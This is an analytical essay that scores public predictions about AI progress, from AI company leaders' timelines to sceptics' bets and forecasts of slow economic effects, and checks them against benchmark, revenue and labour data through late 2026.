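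Google has published a longer record. AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In log-odds, the steps from 25% to 50%, from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 90% are equal, so Google had covered two-thirds of the distance from 25% to 90% when it published the last figure. On this evidence, Amodei had the direction right, but his dates were too early by at least several months for Anthropic and by longer for Google.

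Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction on its anniversary. The post describes expecting to laugh at it, but concludes that Amodei was not exactly right and that his main fault was being "too facile".

AI can also write most of an employer's code without making its programmers much more productive. If a programmer who writes 100 lines a day has AI add 900 lines of minor scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI writes 90% of the code, but the programmer may produce little more of value. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would less than double an engineer's productivity.

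The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human supervision the work needs. In its October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but people still directed most of the work. This is much closer to Amodei's remarks about what programmers would still have to do than to the headlines about his prediction.

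In January 2026 he made a stronger forecast, that AI might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Google DeepMind's figure suggests that AI will not be doing all of that work by January 2027, when the period ends. Whether it will be doing most of it depends on whether steering counts as a large part of the work.

Anthropic's largest prediction is also nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 statement to the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that such models would take two, three or maybe four years, and said he was 70% or 80% confident. If no such system exists by next spring, the company's prediction will have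 failed, but Amodei's could still come true. The results in mathematics already support both predictions, but Hong's trial of the two leading models on Epoch AI's own work counts against them.

In 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a very good record over a decade, but an error of a year is too large for a customer acting on a forecast of three to six months.

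### Musk's dates for general AI

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. When asked that May how long artificial general intelligence would take, he replied "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). He gave no definition, probability or evidence with either statement, so readers could not tell whether he was relying on a trend, on something he had seen at xAI, or on neither.

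The predictions failed under any ordinary reading. An AI smarter than every person should be able to do an ordinary freelance job, but even in November 2026 the best agent failed on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI has solved mathematical problems that no person had managed to solve, which could support a claim that it is now smarter than any human at mathematics. But those results came in 2026, and Musk did not limit his prediction to one subject.

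### AI 2027 against events

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a new scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated how fast each quantity had changed compared with the scenario, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

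Progress was among the slowest on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The benchmark's faulty tasks may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, not the two months the scenario predicted. Its annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

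The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The AI Futures Project averaged them within categories first, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up research also lowered the result. A contributor to the grading explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its view of how useful AI had been at the start.

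The scenario's descriptions of use have been more accurate than its benchmark numbers. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive "in cherry-picked examples" but unreliable in practice. Personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming, and the best performance would cost hundreds of dollars a month. The group judged all of this broadly accurate, and independent tests that year had similar results.

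At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, which moves that date to December 2027. The end of 2027 moves to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Later in 2026 the group revised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of about 75%. Part of the increase came from dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Kokotajlo's expected date for the automation of programming got later during 2025, then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028,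 according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Benchmark scores fell short of *AI 2027*'s forecasts, while revenue exceeded them. We would expect the opposite if forecasters had simply assumed that businesses would adopt each new ability at once.

### How late the leaders were

Todd argued in October 2026 that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd wrote that someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". The conclusion suits Todd, whose 2025 article on the prospects for AI by 2030 had drawn complaints that it repeated the leaders' hype, but it is easy to check against individual predictions.

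| Prediction | Due | Capability | Reliability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Met | Low outside programming | Met for some programmers |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Met on some Anthropic teams | Most changes at Google DeepMind still needed people in October 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any person | End of 2025 | Not met, except later in mathematics | Not met | Not met |
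| Altman: AI produces novel insights | End of 2026 | Met by May 2026 | Low on open problems | Met in mathematics |

Amodei's prediction fits Todd's rule if Anthropic passed 90% by September 2026, 18 months after he made it. It does not hold for the software industry as a whole if Google's 75% is typical of a well-equipped company. Altman's prediction about new discoveries was on time. His prediction about agents was on time in programming, but nearly two years after he made it, agents still failed on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk's predictions have not yet come true.

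Todd scored the forecasts against 18 months of progress, which makes the upper end of the rule hard to test. If a leader promised at the start of that period that something would arrive in six months, Todd could have seen it arrive only if it took 18 months or less. An average delay based only on promises that have come true will therefore be too short, because the slowest ones are not yet included.

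The rule also gives a wide range. A company that hears a product is six months away and plans for anything from six to 18 months has to allow for a threefold difference in cost. Following the rule is still better than ignoring the leaders. Someone who dismissed Amodei's failed prediction in September 2025, and assumed that people would keep writing most code for years, would have been more wrong than Amodei by May 2026.

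### Commercial interest and method

Leaders of AI companies have a reason to predict fast progress, since such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. Every wrong prediction in the table was too early, as this incentive would suggest. Redwood Research points to an opposing incentive at Anthropic, whose plans for reducing AI risks depend partly on people trusting what it says about its models.

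But forecasters with nothing to sell made similar mistakes. The AI Futures Project, which sells no models, predicted faster gains on coding benchmarks than occurred, and the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey was also too high. A commercial motive should exaggerate revenue forecasts the most, yet revenue grew faster than the project's scenario and most surveys predicted. And in 2020, shortly before OpenAI started selling GPT-3, Altman said people were too excited about it.

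The way leaders form their predictions explains their errors better than a motive to sell does. Amodei could see what the best teams at Anthropic were doing, and his forecast was about right for them. But they had the newest models, few limits on using them and colleagues who had built the tools. Generalizing from their experience to "the code" everywhere is like judging a model by its best demonstration. Gwern and Kokotajlo erred for a different reason, also unrelated to sales. They extended technical trends with considerable success, but they had to guess how companies and the public would respond, and most of their worst errors were in those guesses.

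Commercial interest does more to explain what company leaders say after the deadline. In two cases at Anthropic, casual remarks were more flattering than careful counts. Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" when AI was writing about half of the company's merged code, and Cherny put the figure at "pretty much 100%" four months before the company reported just over 80%.

Google DeepMind may be another example. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the article uses "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives scientists in designing,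 training or debugging the next model, and such help could matter a great deal without raising the overall pace.

Redwood Research wants company leaders to make more predictions about the next three to 12 months that are specific enough to grade, such as which software tasks AI will be able to complete without help. These forecasts would also help distinguish between the two explanations. If leaders defined their terms and measured whole companies instead of the best teams, and their dates were still consistently too early, commercial interest would be a much more convincing explanation.

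## Public predictions that language models would fall short

Sceptics have made at least four claims about language models: that they can't do a particular task, that making them larger will stop helping, that they will keep making mistakes, and that they will change the economy slowly. Sceptics were mostly wrong about tasks and have so far been mostly right about mistakes and the economy. The claim about size, as usually stated, was too vague to judge. People often treat the four claims as one position, so a proof found by AI seems to refute a claim about productivity.

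### Tasks that models were not supposed to manage

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has reviewed his own predictions every January since 2019. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he wrote that GPT-3's output "will not let it be part of any serious product". He reasoned that GPT-3 had only words and their relationships, with no model of the world, and he cited prompts from Marcus and Davis that it had failed. Seventeen months later, GitHub made Copilot, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3, generally available. Brooks set no deadline, and "serious" is open to interpretation, but programmers soon found Copilot worth paying for. Even if GPT-3 had no model of the world, a program can suggest useful code without one.

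In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, however large the model was. He believed that no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer the question a little over a year later, so LeCun was wrong about the case he had chosen to show what such models could never do. But the example was famous by then and text explaining it did exist, so GPT-4's answer is weak evidence about his wider view that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works.

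The clearest failure was in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast that AI would make rapid progress in the subject, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. Todd writes that Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted such progress, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. Marcus gave no probability, so his remark can't be scored, but it was a bad guide to the following year. Most of the AI researchers in the surveys would have agreed with him.

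### What the public bets settled

In 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that by June 2025 an AI would draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly, such as a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms. The bet was about image generation, though it is often cited as proof that larger language models fix their predecessors' failures. The AI could make ten pictures of each scene, and only one had to be correct. Alexander claimed victory after three months, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed it. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms. The result supports optimism about capability, but it is weak evidence of reliability because the AI had ten tries at each scene.

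ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, then bet Caplan that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan, who had won 24 public bets in a row, argued from a base rate, saying that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Even if that is true, a technology can fall short of its promoters' claims and still do well on economics exams.

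Three months after Caplan's first test, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan explains that he first suspected his blog post about the exam had got into the training data. For *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he therefore used an exam from a course he had never taught before, and GPT-4 got the highest score. The bet's terms call for six exams, so these two did not settle it. But Caplan can win only if the AI that takes the six exams does worse than GPT-4 did on these two.

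Barnett had been on the sceptical side of an earlier bet. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by January 2026. One person accepted, at $500 a side. Another took a version that ran until 2030, putting up $1,500 against $500. Barnett later explained why he had come to think most of the milestones were too easy.

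| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing already gives 25%, and scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems only need a standard method |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Wrong programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been told |
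| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there in time |
| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Still probably right to bet against it |
| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. He paid before he had formally lost, because he thought he would win only on a technicality. Tamay Besiroglu conceded in December. By 2025 AI had reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the two that involved robots and cars, so someone could have been right to doubt household robots and still have been badly wrong about mathematics.

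The odds of a bet don't necessarily show what the bettors believe. Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500 on the 2030 version, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose.

Marcus has also offered bets. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how he challenged Elon Musk over artificial general intelligence, and how supporters raised the stake to $500,000 within hours. Musk did not reply. In December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by judges whom both men accept. The tasks are:

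- following a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventions
- mastering almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays
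- making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Brundage would need better than a 91% chance of winning to accept those odds in an ordinary bet. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men have promised to donate their own stake whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

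The 2026 results make the bet closer than it looked, but Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. If the judges decide that AI's books and screenplays fall short of prize standard, AI must complete every other task on the list for him to win. The recent proofs might count as Nobel-calibre discoveries, though the bet requires little or no human involvement and OpenAI's staff steered the work on Navier–Stokes. Claude Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form, but one proof does not complete that task, because the bet's clarified test requires success on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

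### Whether larger models would stop improving

The best early argument that size would disappoint is in nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft by the blogger who had found the GPT-3 paper underwhelming. nostalgebraist first set out the enthusiasts' case in four steps:

1. More computing and data will keep lowering a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.
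2. This could continue until only the real unpredictability of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to continue a mathematics textbook or a debate between leading economists.
4. The reductions in loss that developers can afford will make models noticeably more intelligent.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and doubted the fourth. By the Chinchilla formula, PaLM had a loss of 1.92 and GPT-3 had a loss of 2.00, so about eight times the computing lowered the loss by 4%. Nothing in the formula shows how much more a model can do when its loss falls by 4%. If real intelligence needed a hundred more tenfold increases in computing, the first three steps would be true and of no practical interest.

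Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was plainly more intelligent than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought their evidence was poor because it came from prompting. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text plausibly, including text by people who make mistakes, so prompting could badly underestimate its abilities. It could also exaggerate the benefits of size, since a larger model is better at inferring what the prompt's author wants as well as at the task itself. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most tasks despite being about 500 times smaller, so either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores showed or the extra size had achieved very little.

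In an essay published in November 2021, nostalgebraist predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text, but would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their abstract reasoning would remain relatively weak, and "little will come of it". The essay gave no date for these predictions, and nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it by the time it appeared. The prediction about routine work was reasonable, but the one about reasoning was completely wrong.

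The argument about measurement has held up better than the forecast. Developers built reasoning models partly by rewarding them for correct answers to problems whose answers could be checked. Since those models appeared, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen more than twice as fast as before. This fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that predicting more text was a slow way to improve reasoning, though models had already been improving steadily.

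Marcus made the claim about size more often than anyone. At the end of 2024, he wrote in *Review of past predictions* that his warnings since 2022 about "pure scaling" seemed to have been confirmed, because many people in the industry now said that returns were diminishing. In February 2025, he argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence despite about half a trillion dollars of investment.

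The faster trend on Epoch AI's index had begun in September 2024, three months before Marcus announced the confirmation. A reader who took him to mean that models would improve more slowly would have been badly wrong about the next two years. Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of improvement would all keep working until 2028, as they have so far. These were training larger models on more text, training them on tasks with rewards, giving them more time to think, and building better agents around them.

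Marcus can reply that only the first of these is pure scaling. His prediction is too vague to settle, because he did not say in advance which results would count against it. If he meant that larger models trained on more text would not be enough, he may well have been right, but he was wrong if he meant that spending more on computing would stop improving the models.

The same difficulty affects Marcus's prediction that 2025 might bring no "GPT-5 level" model, meaning one that the AI community would consider a huge leap. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment with it among the signs of a possible bubble. Judged by the model's reception, Marcus was right. But GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as those GPT-4 could, which is a huge leap by most standards. Users had seen several improved models in between, so GPT-5 looked like a small step from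 the one they already had.

### Mistakes that persist

*Review of past predictions* ends with 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. A year later Marcus counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" ones as correct. They included predictions that artificial general intelligence would not arrive, that models would keep hallucinating (presenting false statements as fact), and that agents would be endlessly hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses. The outside grader of *2025 in AI predictions* agreed with him that no system had done more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025.

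The score is accurate on the whole, but many of the predictions were easy. Nine of the 17 forecast that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or reasoning errors. Predictions like these would earn very little credit on Arb Research's scale. The count also left out the less confident predictions, and some of those did badly. Marcus thought 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose by two-thirds. He had already admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024.

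Predictions that errors will persist have held, and they are useful to anyone deciding whether to check a model's work. They are much less useful for deciding whether to use the model at all, because they don't include an error rate. They would hold even if the rate fell from 30% to 3%. A forecast that agents would fail on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index was right in both October 2025 and November 2026, but the number of projects the best agent completed rose more than 16-fold in between.

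Brooks takes a similar view of mistakes but draws a more practical conclusion. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions that relied on nonexistent functions in Apple's software. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he accepts that coding assistants have since made real progress. He credits this to restrictions and checks built around the models, and expects companies to compete over such controls until 2036. He also predicts that models that can explain which data led to an answer will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He is probably right that controls matter, but this last prediction is hard to test because nobody has said how to measure whether such models were key.

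In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would build on work already published. Language models fit this well, though Brooks says he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He also expected a conversational assistant with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and now marks this prediction as too optimistic. A more lenient grader might have counted it as correct, because ChatGPT was already storing some information about its users between conversations, but Brooks wanted an agent that follows how a person's life changes from day to day.

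Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes a good score easier to get. In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more of them before their dates arrived. One was that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028, which is correct even if such a robot never arrives. His record therefore shows that he has seldom been too pessimistic about robots, cars and space travel, but not that he is good at predicting when things will happen. He says he was, if anything, too optimistic in those fields. Few of his predictions are about language models.

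### Slow effects on the economy

Brooks makes the fourth claim most fully in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026. He argues that a research idea takes ten to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that excitement can then spread very quickly. Software typically takes another 20 years or more to be adopted at scale, because companies wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change how they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Reshaping the whole economy has taken more than 50 years of large-scale use, as with electricity in homes. He thinks forecasters go wrong when they see progress on one of these time scales and expect it on another.

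When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. But the number of users has grown much faster than his 20-year timescale would suggest, with almost a billion people using AI systems a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. Brooks could fairly answer that typing questions into a chatbot is not the same as reorganising a business around it, though that distinction makes his timescale harder to test.

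Barnett drew much the same distinction, between benchmark results and large economic effects, when he lost confidence in his bet on benchmarks. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected long delays between the two because of regulation, war and other obstacles.

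The claim that AI's effects would be slow has so far held for the economy as a whole, even though AI has begun proving famous theorems. Even Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) put growth in output per hour over the past year at the low end of its range for the previous two years.

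This is less surprising given how little work AI assisted with, which was about 5.7% at the end of 2025 by Todd's figure. If AI cut the time for that work by a quarter, total working time would fall by only 1.4%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal changes in productivity. The claim could stop being true if AI were used more widely. If it assisted with half of all work and saved the same share of time, total working time would fall by 12.5%.

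Marcus's prediction that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025 was correct by a wide margin. The evidence on jobs is mixed and mostly concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. But *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Something other than AI must explain at least part of the Canadian fall.

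AI is also affecting the economy quickly through the amount companies spend to build it. Fortune reported a calculation that in the first half of 2025 data-centre investment added as much to US growth as consumer spending, which is 70% of the economy. In the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) linked the latest upward revision of that figure partly to the AI build-out. This spending counts as output whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful, so it isn't evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

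Some sceptics expected that investment to collapse. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), set revenue thresholds for a crash by the end of 2026, including less than $400 million a year for Anthropic. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about one in four. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It also had an operating loss of $567 million, so Gary Marcus's doubts about profits have held up better than predictions of collapsing sales.

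Marcus predicted for 2026 that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. In November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Despite this apparently clear miss, no share price can prove him wrong, because he had written that valuations "may go up before they fall" and gave no date for the fall.

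In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They nevertheless argue that its effects will be slow, because the pace will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They therefore want to reform institutions, and they consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The 2026 proofs are compatible with this position, although they contradict the claim that models could not do mathematics.

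Evidence from workplaces mostly supports these predictions. The software company that He and colleagues studied ran short of reviewers, and Demirer and colleagues found far more new code than new releases. Scientists have the same problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. A better model would produce even more hypotheses, but somebody would still have to run the experiments.

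Kapoor and his colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. There is clearly a gap, since the best models get nearly everything right on FrontierMath but still fail on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. It is less clear that the gap is growing. In log-odds, the best score on FrontierMath's main set rose faster (3.1 in about nine months) than the best score on the Remote Labor Index (3.3 in about 13 months), but part of the FrontierMath gain came from Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems. If agents soon become good at work specified less carefully than the index's freelance projects, companies will need fewer people to direct and check them, and the case for slow effects will be much weaker.
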